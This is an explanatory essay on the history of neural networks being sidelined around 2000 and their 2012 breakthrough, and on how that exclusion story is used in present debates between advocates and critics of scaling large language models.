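# The exclusion of neural networks as an argument in debates about AI

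## The exclusion of neural networks and the argument built on it

A neural network is a computer model made of many simple connected units. It learns from data by adjusting the strength of the connections. Almost all leading AI systems are now neural networks, but around 2000 most researchers in machine learning (the study of programs that learn from data) had given up on them. Some who kept working on them report that conferences rejected their papers because they were about neural networks. In 2012 a neural network won a prominent image recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years the method dominated the field.

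People now bring up this episode in arguments about quite different questions. Some who expect AI models to keep improving as companies make them larger use it against sceptics. Others, who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, use it against experts who find the warning far-fetched. An interview from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) presents questioning authority as an important theme throughout the history of machine learning. In this report, the exclusion story is the account in which experts wrongly shut neural networks out and a persistent minority proved right. The exclusion argument is the inference from that story that listeners should discount some expert opinion today.

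### From backpropagation to AlexNet

Each unit in a neural network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of a network that takes in the brightness of every pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit and produces a probability for each of the ten digits. The weights start out random. When the network processes a picture of a 2 during training, the training program strengthens the connections that make the answer "2" more likely and weakens those that make other answers more likely. After enough pictures, the network usually gets new ones right too.

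The neural networks of the 1950s had one layer of adjustable weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a 1969 book that this greatly limits the patterns such a network can recognise. Adding layers would have removed the limits, but nobody had an efficient way to train deeper networks, because it is hard to predict how changing a weight in the middle of one will affect the output. Symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules, dominated the following years, and by the 1980s neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

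In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a solution, backpropagation, in *Nature*. It starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards. For each connection in the last layer, it calculates whether strengthening the connection slightly would increase or reduce the error. It uses those results to do the same for the layer before, and so on back to the input, then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. Seppo Linnainmaa (1970) and Paul Werbos (1974) had anticipated the idea, as Cardon, Cointet and Mazières note in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), but the 1986 paper made it popular. Backpropagation raised hopes because one procedure could train networks of almost any shape, and the networks would learn the features that programmers had been designing by hand.

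Some of those hopes came true quickly. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun trained networks to read handwritten zip codes, and by 1996 the technology was in commercial machines for reading bank checks. But networks did badly on harder problems. In the prologue to a reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton recall that networks with many layers proved very difficult to train, though these were the ones that should have done best. LeCun's explanation, which Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning* transcribes, is that computer vision researchers had only a few thousand training images. A large network would learn those perfectly and then do poorly on new ones.

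Meanwhile a rival method had appeared, the support vector machine, which dates in its modern form from 1992. It sorts examples into classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It worked very well on small datasets and had a mathematical guarantee that neural networks lacked. If a model's error is the height of a landscape, training is a walk downhill. A support vector machine's landscape is a single bowl (the technical word is "convex"), so the walk ends at the lowest point, whereas a neural network's may have many valleys, and the walk can end in a poor one. Hinton adds the more mundane reason, again in Deep Dojo's transcription, that the other methods were easier for a novice to apply and did as well or better on many problems.

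Cardon and colleagues date the worst period to 1995–2007, when institutional support for neural networks became very rare and a small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept the work going with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. In 2007, after the main machine learning conference refused their papers, the group held its own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and drove participants there. LeCun's talk was titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

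The change came through ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built, and its annual contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. The best entry of 2010 used a support vector machine and had an error rate of 28.2%, according to ImageNet's results for that year. The 2011 winner also used support vector machines. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered the neural network now called AlexNet. It had an error rate of 15.3% in ImageNet's official results, while the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%.

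The 15.3% entry used extra training images from a larger ImageNet release. With only the contest's images, the team scored 16.4%, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with the runner-up's and still leaves a gap of almost ten points. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, calls the team the "undisputed winner" and the year a turning point. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors across the whole image. LeCun had been building such networks since the 1980s, but AlexNet differed in size. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had 60 million and was trained for about a week on two graphics chips. Over the next year or two, computer vision researchers switched to the method under the name deep learning, which means the use of neural networks with many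 layers. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

### Bengio's recollection and other testimony

The claim that neural networks were excluded, rather than merely unpopular, depends heavily on what participants remember. The best-known recollection is Bengio's, from an interview with him, Hinton and LeCun recorded at a conference in 2014. It was released as an episode of the podcast Talking Machines, *The History of Machine Learning from the Inside Out*, which Robohub's *Talking Machines* (2015) carried on 26 February. Speaking of the late 1990s and early 2000s, Bengio said, "I had to twist my students' arms to do work on neural nets." The students were afraid that reviewers would reject their papers.

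Two written versions of Bengio's remark circulate. In KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015), he says only that students feared their papers would be rejected and that this happened quite a bit. The fuller version, in Deep Dojo, adds that the students expected rejection because of their subject, and that it happened "for all the wrong reasons", such as "We don't do neural nets anymore." This addition turns an account of ordinary academic rejection into an accusation that reviewers judged the topic instead of the work.

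Bengio was an interested party, speaking more than a decade later and after his side had won. Some of the other evidence doesn't have those weaknesses. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 conference paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, appeared long before anyone could claim vindication. It reports a remark by the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine learning conference, that in 2000 the words "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance, while "support vector machines" correlated positively. This is striking for a conference with "neural" in its name, but the correlation doesn't show whether reviewers were prejudiced or the stronger researchers had moved to other topics and were sending in better papers.

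An anonymous computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that nobody in the lab wanted to have lunch with LeCun when he visited, and that anyone who said they were making a neural network couldn't publish a paper. This account is more persuasive than a complaint from neural network researchers because the speaker belonged to the group that shunned them. But it relies on memory, and the same researcher misremembered both error rates from the 2012 contest, giving them as 17% and 27.03%, although the gap between them is about right.

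According to KDnuggets, LeCun's own example is a paper on neural networks that a computer vision conference rejected in 2011. The reviewers, LeCun said, didn't know convolutional networks and objected that nobody could understand what went on inside them. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe what seems to be the same rejection in the prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, though they place it in the year of the contest. They say the stated reason was that a paper using neural networks offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

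### Three claims that the story runs together

People who cite the exclusion of neural networks usually make three claims at once: that the field shut neural networks out, that this was a mistake by the standards of the time, and that listeners should therefore give experts' views less weight on some question today. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and the second or third can be false even if the one before it is true.

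The claim that the field shut neural networks out is a historical one, and the testimony above supports it fairly well for the main machine learning and computer vision conferences. But it needs some qualification. Banks kept using LeCun's check readers. Cardon and colleagues counted citations across the scientific literature and found that research on neural networks overtook symbolic AI from the mid-1990s, during the supposed winter. And when Hinton, LeCun and Bengio wrote in a 2015 review that the mainstream had largely forsaken convolutional networks until 2012, *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* called this misleading. The critique cites a convolutional network that won a well-publicised contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011 and did three times better than the nearest rival program. "Excluded" is best taken to mean that the work was hard to publish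 in certain prestigious places, hard to fund and hard to recruit students for, not that it was banned.

The later success of neural networks shows that the pessimists' predictions were wrong, but it doesn't show that the exclusion was an error by the standards of the time. To show that, one would have to show that the evidence available in 2000 favoured neural networks, or that reviewers held papers on them to a harsher standard than others. One reader of the Understanding AI article replied that the conventional wisdom had been right, since the parts that made up AlexNet didn't work until someone combined them.

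The standards for judging methods also changed. Dotan and Milli (2019) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that as researchers adopted deep learning after 2012, they began to compare models mainly in settings with plenty of data and computing power. Deep learning does best in those settings, while support vector machines and other methods can often do better on small datasets. The rejection of LeCun's paper fits this pattern. If reviewers expect a vision paper to explain how vision works, a network that nobody can interpret does badly by that standard, however few mistakes it makes.

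The claim about today's experts doesn't follow even if both historical claims are true. It concerns different people, and some of today's most prominent experts are researchers the field once ignored. It also usually concerns a different kind of question. Reviewers in 2000 were deciding which method deserved space at a conference, while an expert who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe is making a forecast about the whole world.

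### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the exclusion argument goes roughly like this:

1. Around 2000, most machine learning experts dismissed neural networks, and conferences and reviewers acted on that judgement.
2. A minority persisted, and from 2012 onwards results proved the minority right.
3. The majority's dismissal was therefore an error, and one that better judgement could have avoided at the time.
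4. Most experts today dismiss some other view. Call it V.
5. Today's experts dismiss V for the same sorts of reasons that led the earlier experts astray.
6. Therefore, we should discount today's experts when they dismiss V.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5, the claim that the two dismissals are alike in the relevant way, but people can tell the whole story without stating it. Without that premise, V could be nearly anything that experts reject, including perpetual motion. People can also easily substitute incompatible claims for V. Understanding AI observes that AI companies take AlexNet as a reason to train ever larger models on ever more data. It then raises the possibility that the better lesson is the opposite, that it's a mistake to become too attached to the conventional wisdom, which is now the belief in larger models.

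The conclusion is also vague, since "discount" can mean anything from a slight doubt to a complete reversal. The weak conclusion is only that experts can be wrong. The middle one is that these particular experts are less reliable on this question than they seem. The strong one is that V, the view they dismiss, is probably right.

The two forms are far apart. An outsider who knows only that nearly all the experts reject V might give it, say, a 5% chance of being true. Hearing that experts can be wrong should not change that estimate, because the 5% already allows for it. The weak form is true, and it is a fair reply to anyone who treats expert opinion as proof, though few people do.

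The middle form could reasonably raise the outsider's probability for V to 10% or 20%, if the case for premise 5 is good. The increase is limited because learning that the experts are unreliable makes their rejection of V less informative but doesn't make it evidence for V. Somebody who stopped trusting them entirely would return to the probability they would have given V if the experts had never spoken, which may still be low if V is surprising or very specific.

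The strong form requires the probability of V to be above 50%. This would take either good evidence for V itself or a pattern of expert-dismissed views turning out to be right more often than not. If there is good evidence for V, the argument doesn't need the history of neural networks. That history is one case in which a dismissed view was right, and it became famous because the view turned out to be right.

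## How advocates of scaling use the story

Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and its computing power. Its advocates believe that experts wrongly dismiss it today as they once dismissed neural networks. They can be defending either of two claims. The modest claim is that larger models will keep getting better. The much stronger claim, called the scaling hypothesis, is that scaling suitable neural networks is enough, or nearly enough, to produce general intelligence. Advocates don't always make clear which they are defending, and a critic can accept the modest claim while rejecting the hypothesis. The dispute is mostly about large language models, the neural networks behind today's AI assistants, which learn mainly by predicting text.

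### Conviction as the missing ingredient

Ilya Sutskever, who co-authored the AlexNet paper with two others, later co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In an early 2020 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he said that the ideas behind deep learning already existed, but the field lacked labelled data, computing power and "conviction". By conviction he meant the belief that existing methods would work if given enough data and computing power.

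In 2010 James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch. Sutskever also knew that a person can recognise an object in a tenth of a second, in which time a neuron fires only about ten times. Ten steps of processing therefore seemed to be enough, which convinced him that a large ten-layer network should be able to recognise objects too, given plenty of labelled pictures. He still doubted that he would have enough computing power until Alex Krizhevsky wrote very fast code for training networks on graphics chips.

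A sceptic in 2011 could have examined each step of that reasoning. This makes the reasoning more useful than conviction, which people with bad ideas also have. Conviction does explain who runs an expensive experiment that most people expect to fail.

Sutskever thinks the field underestimated neural networks, but he doesn't think the doubters were foolish. When the interviewer remarked that people hadn't believed in neural networks for a couple of decades, he answered that the networks "really did not work on anything" and that it was "pretty rational" to say they had no traction.

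Advocates tend to repeat only half of this. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern Branwen, is probably the best-known essay in favour of scaling. It quotes Sutskever on conviction but leaves out the concession he made less than two minutes later. It does include a recollection by the AI researcher Peter Norvig that supports the same point as the concession. Around 1981, after hearing Geoffrey Hinton speak at Berkeley, Norvig and some fellow students built a neural network. It learned a toy logical function, but when they ran it on a real problem overnight and for another day, it found no solution, and they went back to knowledge-based systems. Gwern estimates that a 2020 chip could do that whole computation in 0.8 milliseconds.

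The anecdote is good evidence that computing power was the limiting factor. The students had tried the method and couldn't wait thirty years for the hardware, so the anecdote does little to show that anyone behaved badly.

In 2020, Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the money and chips to build something like OpenAI's latest model but hadn't done so. Gwern's explanation was that they didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis. In his account, DeepMind expected to find the right algorithms piece by piece and scale each one up, while OpenAI was betting that simple networks would work if they were large enough.

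### A rule drawn from several episodes

One success can't show that conviction usually leads to success. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on more evidence. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. He argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have eventually outperformed, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge.

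He also explains why this happens. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to get better results. But computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a typical project, vastly more of it becomes available. A simple method that can use the extra computation then overtakes an elaborate one that can't.

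Chess is Sutton's clearest case. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Most computer chess researchers had been trying to build human understanding of the game into their programs and, Sutton writes, "were not good losers". The same thing happened in Go two decades later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and other features by hand, then replaced them with deep learning.

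This argument is better than the exclusion story on its own, and it barely relies on that story. Neural networks appear in it only as the latest step in speech and vision. The chess program won by search, with little learning, and the speech systems of the 1970s used a statistical method that deep learning later displaced. The rule also doesn't fit the support vector machine very well, because that was a general learning method too. A conference that preferred it to neural networks in 2000 wasn't choosing human knowledge over computation. The rule fits computer vision better, because researchers there fed hand-designed features into their support vector machines.

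Sutton chose his own examples. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a later study of twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found "strong adherence" to his principles. The study is more systematic than Sutton's selection, but computer vision was already one of his examples.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, object to the list itself. In their 2022 post *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, published on AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the rule fails outside narrow tasks with clear right answers. They cite a study of data scientists working on car loans, who struggled even to define what their model should predict. One reader objected that language, unlike chess, was never a narrow domain, though some tasks within it are. If the reader is right, the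 success of language models supports Sutton's view, since they now perform many text tasks that nobody designed them for individually.

Sutton's rule is about which kind of method wins. Even if it had always held, it would only make it likely that whatever produces general intelligence will use a lot of computing power. Large language models might be that method, or only the best one so far.

### The critics' record

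Gwern uses GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, to argue for scaling. It had 175 billion adjustable weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and was trained only to predict the next word in text from the internet. Yet it could translate, unscramble anagrams, do some arithmetic and pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Gwern concluded that making a plain network much larger produces abilities that researchers thought needed clever design.

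His essay mixes a complaint about the critics' record, a claim that measured curves deserve more trust than authority, and a theory about the critics' motives. Any of these could be right without the others.

Gwern uses the exclusion story to criticize the record of deep learning's critics. He writes that in 2010, everyone who truly believed in deep learning could have fit in a moderate-sized conference room. The rest of the field, by his account, dismissed the remaining connectionists, researchers who held that neural networks could produce intelligence, as deluded fanatics. He says eminent people were still wrongly predicting failure in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and that most of them didn't admit their mistake. He concludes that the fanatics deserve "all honor" and the critics "shame and humiliation".

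To establish this, someone would have to collect dated predictions from both critics and advocates, including the forgotten ones, and score them all by the same rules, which Gwern doesn't do. His best evidence is a forecast that the roboticist Hans Moravec published in 1998. Moravec expected affordable computers to reach a level between a lizard's brain and a mouse's in the 2010s, and to rival a human's in the 2020s. He also expected AI researchers to have to wait for cheap machines, because the owners of supercomputers would keep them for work like physics simulations. AlexNet's creators trained it on a machine that cost perhaps $1,500, not far from the price Moravec had in mind.

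That forecast is impressive, but it is mainly about hardware, and Gwern singled it out after it had come true. He also relies on hindsight when he illustrates the tone of experts who reassure the public, citing a 1940 *Scientific American* article about the atomic bomb, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", rather than an article whose reassurance proved correct.

Gwern is unusually candid about his own record, which makes his essay a good test of his standard. He was "highly skeptical" of scaling's advocates when he became interested in AI in 2004. Shortly before GPT-3, he still suspected that the gains from scaling had begun to tail off and that it might be hard to justify going much beyond 100 billion weights. He knows of no one who predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did.

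This is hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere in the essay that everything was "easily predicted" by those who listened to the right people. It also weakens his challenge to anyone still certain that general AI is decades away. He asks whether they predicted abilities like GPT-3's in writing, but nearly everyone failed to do that, including the advocates. The advocates were right about the direction when many critics were wrong, which is a weaker but still significant point.

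He was less accurate about how companies would react. In the essay, he calls it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He later asks whether GPT-3 will start one, leading to schemes that seemed far-fetched at the time, a question answered "Roughly, yes" in an editor's note from October 2025.

The follow-up essay shows the same weakness. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern made a long list of forecasts in 2022 and later marked many of them himself. He considers one prediction largely true, that deep learning would take over the analysis of data in tables, and another unproven, that the largest vision models would stop misclassifying images designed to trick them. He thinks his most important mistake was expecting the big technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use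 their models directly, which they did after ChatGPT's success panicked them.

### What the curves measure

The case for trusting measured curves doesn't depend on anybody's reputation. As a language model predicts text, researchers measure its loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. In early 2020 OpenAI researchers found that loss falls smoothly as models, data and computing power grow. For computing power, Gwern uses the formula

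loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the amount of computation in training, in petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations per second, kept up for a day). GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of about 1.73. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.90, so the loss drops by roughly a tenth each time. With a thousand times GPT-3's computation it would be about 1.24.

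GPT-3 used far more computation than the earlier models, and its results still roughly followed the trend. Because of that record, the curve is better evidence than an eminent person's hunch about how loss will change with somewhat more computation. The curve would be equally good evidence if neural networks had always been popular.

An advocate also has to show that lower loss brings the abilities people care about, and Gwern has an argument for this. He asks the reader to imagine a model learning to predict English one character at a time, with the error measured in bits. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces the error to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People's error is about 0.7 bits. By the time a model gets close to that, it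 has learned the easy regularities, and its remaining errors come from not knowing things like the fact that ice cream put in a freezer won't melt. Gwern argues that removing those errors requires reasoning and knowledge of the world, so a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand what a person understands.

Gwern admits that this argument never convinced him before GPT-3. It establishes that a sufficiently good predictor would be intelligent, but not that training would ever produce one. There might not be enough text in the world, or the network might use its capacity to memorise ever more facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that these obstacles were smaller than he had feared. But he says he doesn't know what abilities a further large drop in loss would bring, and isn't aware of anyone who does.

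Getting dates from the curve also requires assumptions about money and efficiency. Gwern calculates, in an extrapolation he himself calls irresponsible, that matching human prediction would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation. The largest training runs would reach that level in 2027 if their computation kept doubling every 3.4 months, though he notes that most people expected the trend to break. When he extrapolates instead from how fast training was getting cheaper, he finds that the cost would not fall to about a billion dollars until 2038. The eleven-year difference comes entirely from the assumptions.

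So this argument needs evidence that the curves hold well beyond the range in which researchers first measured them, and that a model's loss reliably predicts how much useful work it can do. Evidence for the first has accumulated, and Gwern reported in 2022 that the curves still hadn't bent. Evidence for the second has to come from testing what models can do.

### Identity and status

The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports on a talk that OpenAI's chief executive gave at Stanford in mid-2026. Altman said that these researchers had been too confident about what scaling couldn't do. He added that some people tie their identity to a position and can't give it up when the data proves them wrong. He was responding to critics such as Yann LeCun, himself one of the researchers the field once neglected.

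Sutton and Gwern both point to researchers' motives. Sutton writes that the defeated chess researchers had wanted methods based on human input to win. Gwern thinks AI researchers care mostly about supporting the status quo and staying respectable, and would make the same public statements whether the scaling hypothesis was true or false.

Evidence for this would have to distinguish motive from honest disagreement, for instance by showing that researchers with no stake in a rival method changed their minds sooner after seeing the same results. None of the three offers such evidence, and Gwern's own history is a small counterexample. He doubted scaling for years, with no obvious career reason to, because he thought the necessary computers and algorithms didn't exist. He changed his mind when they did.

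Even if the diagnosis of the critics is correct, it is only a reason to disregard their opinions. Advocates also have a stake in the debate. Altman runs a company whose success depends on large language models. According to Gwern, OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by betting on scaling. An organisation in that position could reasonably make that bet without being at all sure that scaling would work.

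It is also unclear whom Altman's charge covers, because he doesn't hold the scaling hypothesis in its strongest form. At Stanford he said that language models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks requiring good judgement. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, quotes another talk in which Altman bet that someone will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer, the network design behind current language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Marcus takes this as a retreat. It needn't be one, since larger models can keep improving while something important is still missing. But on that reading, Altman can hardly fault researchers who said only that scaling wouldn't be enough by itself.

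His better argument at Stanford was that an OpenAI model had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture that capable people had long failed to resolve, so language models can produce new knowledge. This refutes critics who said they couldn't, regardless of anyone's identity or motives.

### Technical barriers and social ones

Narayanan and Kapoor grant in AI as Normal Technology that deep learning researchers have a history of proving sceptics wrong. But they suggest that the researchers have told each other the story of their unfair neglect so often that it has produced an us-versus-them mentality. After decades of hearing that neural networks can't do this or that, the researchers assume that anyone who doubts AI's ability to predict crime or job performance is another uninformed outsider. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that many researchers in the field consider hype acceptable.

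This is plausible, but like Altman's remarks about identity, it explains why people might hold a belief without showing that the belief is false. The post also has no survey or interviews to support it.

Their other objection is stronger because it concerns the world rather than anyone's psychology. In the 1980s neural networks lacked data and computing power, and both eventually became available. They argue that the barriers AI now faces are partly social. A hospital or a car maker can't release a system that works in most cases if one failure could kill somebody, and getting the last 10% right is most of the work. Professional work involves more than an outsider can see. Making a network larger doesn't determine what a lender should count as a good loan. If they are right, past success in overcoming technical obstacles is a poor guide to how fast AI will change medicine or transport.

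Part of the 2022 post has aged badly. It described deep learning as working well in "a limited set of domains and tasks", said of self-driving cars that "we're still waiting", and called it a "fanciful goal" to align a supposedly imminent general AI with humanity's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor put things differently in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they called both normal and transformative, and opposed treating AI as something like a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

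By November 2026 their views had shifted further. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They once cited self-driving cars as an unkept promise, but now cite them as a technology that people resist although it is safer than human drivers. They still emphasise social barriers, and expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities does.

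Advocates of scaling can fairly count much of this shift in their favour, since two of their most careful critics have moved a long way towards their view of what the technology would be able to do. The shift also counts against the theory that critics can't give up a position, because these two gave up several.

Advocates can also reply that social barriers sometimes fall quickly. Gwern expected fear of bad publicity to keep the large companies from releasing their models, but a single popular product overcame it. Self-driving cars are the opposite case. Gwern predicted in 2022 that demands for extreme reliability and the companies' caution would prevent major progress over the next two years, however good the models became. Narayanan and Kapoor reason in much the same way. Neither example shows how long hospitals or courts will take to adopt AI, and the history of neural networks doesn't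 either, because the obstacles that AlexNet overcame were technical.

Part of the disagreement is still technical. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. An advocate might recall that reviewers once rejected papers on neural networks too. The comparison is weak unless reviewers rejected the agents' papers for their origin and not their quality, but it does point to the difficulty of relying on expert opinion, which is most of the evidence on open-ended research for now. Sutskever's solution to endless debate was a hard benchmark whose results nobody could deny, as ImageNet's were in 2012, but open-ended research has no such benchmark.

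## How critics of scaling claim the same story

Yann LeCun, one of the researchers the field once neglected, now argues that it is making a similar mistake by concentrating on large language models. Others who doubt that scaling is enough make the same kind of complaint, describing the advocates of scaling as the establishment and other approaches as the neglected ideas.

### Which history the critics invoke

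LeCun came close to drawing the parallel explicitly in an October 2024 interview, Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024). The interviewer recalled that industry had hesitated over his convolutional networks in the late 1980s, and asked whether history was repeating itself. "I think that is the case for LLMs" (large language models), he replied. He said he had seen dominant approaches overturned several times, listing speech recognition in 2009–10, computer vision in 2013 and language in 2016. He expected robotics to be next.

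That is a general history of upheavals, and the interviewer's question was about the 1980s. LeCun didn't mention the rejections of the 2000s, although he lived through them. The exclusion story often comes from journalists writing about him. In a New York Times interview from January 2026, which DT Next carried as *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching into a dead end*, the reporter recalls that most researchers thought neural networks hopeless when LeCun took them up as a student. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes a Financial Times profile that makes much the same point. Both passages are about the slump before backpropagation became popular, a different episode from the one around 2000.

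In the Times interview, LeCun himself complains about the present. He says a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley leaves little room for other approaches and that the whole industry has been "LLM-pilled". In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the belief that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He wants to build world models, which predict the results of actions and use those predictions to plan. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded the company AMI Labs to build them.

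Advocates of scaling admire Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, but he doesn't share their faith in language models. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025, he said that AI is "subject to bandwagons and fashions". He called himself "in some sense a contrarian", content to be out of step with his field for decades "because occasionally I have been proved right in the past". He didn't mention the exclusion of neural networks, and "occasionally" is more modest than what people usually claim when they tell that story. He also appealed to an older majority, saying he would rather be called a classicist because his views agree with what thinkers in many fields have long believed about the mind.

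Gary Marcus, who wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic AI, focuses on how neural network researchers treated symbolic AI once they were no longer outsiders. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), he writes that LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio hoped in the early 2010s to banish symbols entirely. In 2015 Hinton gave a talk called "Aetherial Symbols", which likened symbols to one of the biggest blunders in the history of science. Marcus says that symbol manipulation was "a dirty word" among supporters of deep learning throughout that decade. In December 2018 he challenged them over what he called their "imperialist" attitude, according to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. His 2022 essay doesn't discuss the conferences of the 2000s.

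### Whether anyone is being shut out now

Most of Marcus's evidence shows that influential people scorned symbols as a dead end, not that reviewers rejected good papers. Hinton's recollection of 2007 is closer to the evidence Marcus would need. He told VentureBeat in 2022 that having two deep learning papers at one conference "wasn't appropriate". Marcus also reports that several leaders of deep learning came out in favour of hybrids in 2022, and he reads an essay by LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning as a concession to his side. Hybrids are hardly taboo if they have that much support among the leaders of deep learning.

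Ilya Sutskever's explanation does not depend on prejudice. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said companies loved scaling as a low-risk investment because more data and computing power reliably produced a better model, while research might produce nothing. As a result, everyone did the same thing, and scaling "sucked out all the air in the room". He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

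Within days, Sutskever corrected readers who took this as an announcement that scaling was over. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports him saying that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing. This is consistent with the modest claim about scaling but contradicts the scaling hypothesis.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses the history of neural networks most explicitly. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the "lost decades" of neural networks. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which means doing many simple operations at once. Ordinary processors carried out instructions one at a time and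 moved all their data along a single channel. The chips that could do the job were made for video games, and researchers only began to use them for neural networks in the 2000s. Meanwhile, the standard programming languages of AI, Lisp and Prolog, suited symbolic AI.

Hooker thinks the same thing may be happening again, this time in favour of neural networks. Chip makers design for the multiplications that today's networks need, so an idea that needs something else starts at a disadvantage. She cites a 2019 paper on capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance collapsed on the specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about the transformer and suggests that chips built around it could sideline text diffusion, another way of generating text.

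This is a better argument than an appeal to herd behaviour because it identifies a cause that operated in the past and gives reason to think it still does. It gives some support to the exclusion argument's missing premise, that the two dismissals are alike. But it can't show that any particular neglected idea is good. Capsule networks might be slow on modern chips and also a poor idea. Hooker acknowledges that it's hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

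Her evidence that scaling was reaching its limits has held up less well. She compared two image recognition networks whose accuracy differed by about one percentage point, though one had almost twice as many adjustable weights as the other. She also thought the cost of larger models was becoming painfully obvious, and gave an estimate of over $12 million for training GPT-3. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus cites a report that a single recent family of models cost $10 billion to develop. The first figure covers training and the second covers development, but companies were clearly willing to pay far more than Hooker's example suggested.

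The best-known critics are also much better off than the neural network researchers of 2000. Brown University puts AMI Labs' funding at over $1 billion, and Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion. Bengio had to persuade reluctant students, while LeCun advises graduate students to stay away from language models because big companies already have enormous resources for them. That is sensible advice about where a student can contribute, and would be even if language models were the route to human-level AI. Less famous researchers with unfashionable ideas may well have a harder time, but they are not the ones making the comparison in public.

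### Two different bets

The exclusion story encourages people to equate belief in neural networks with belief in scaling, and so to take the success of neural networks as vindicating scaling. The excluded minority treated these as separate beliefs. Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, recalls that around 2008 Bengio advised him to focus on inventing algorithms rather than bet on scaling. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Ng (2024) describes himself as "on the fringe" at the time for wanting to make networks larger.

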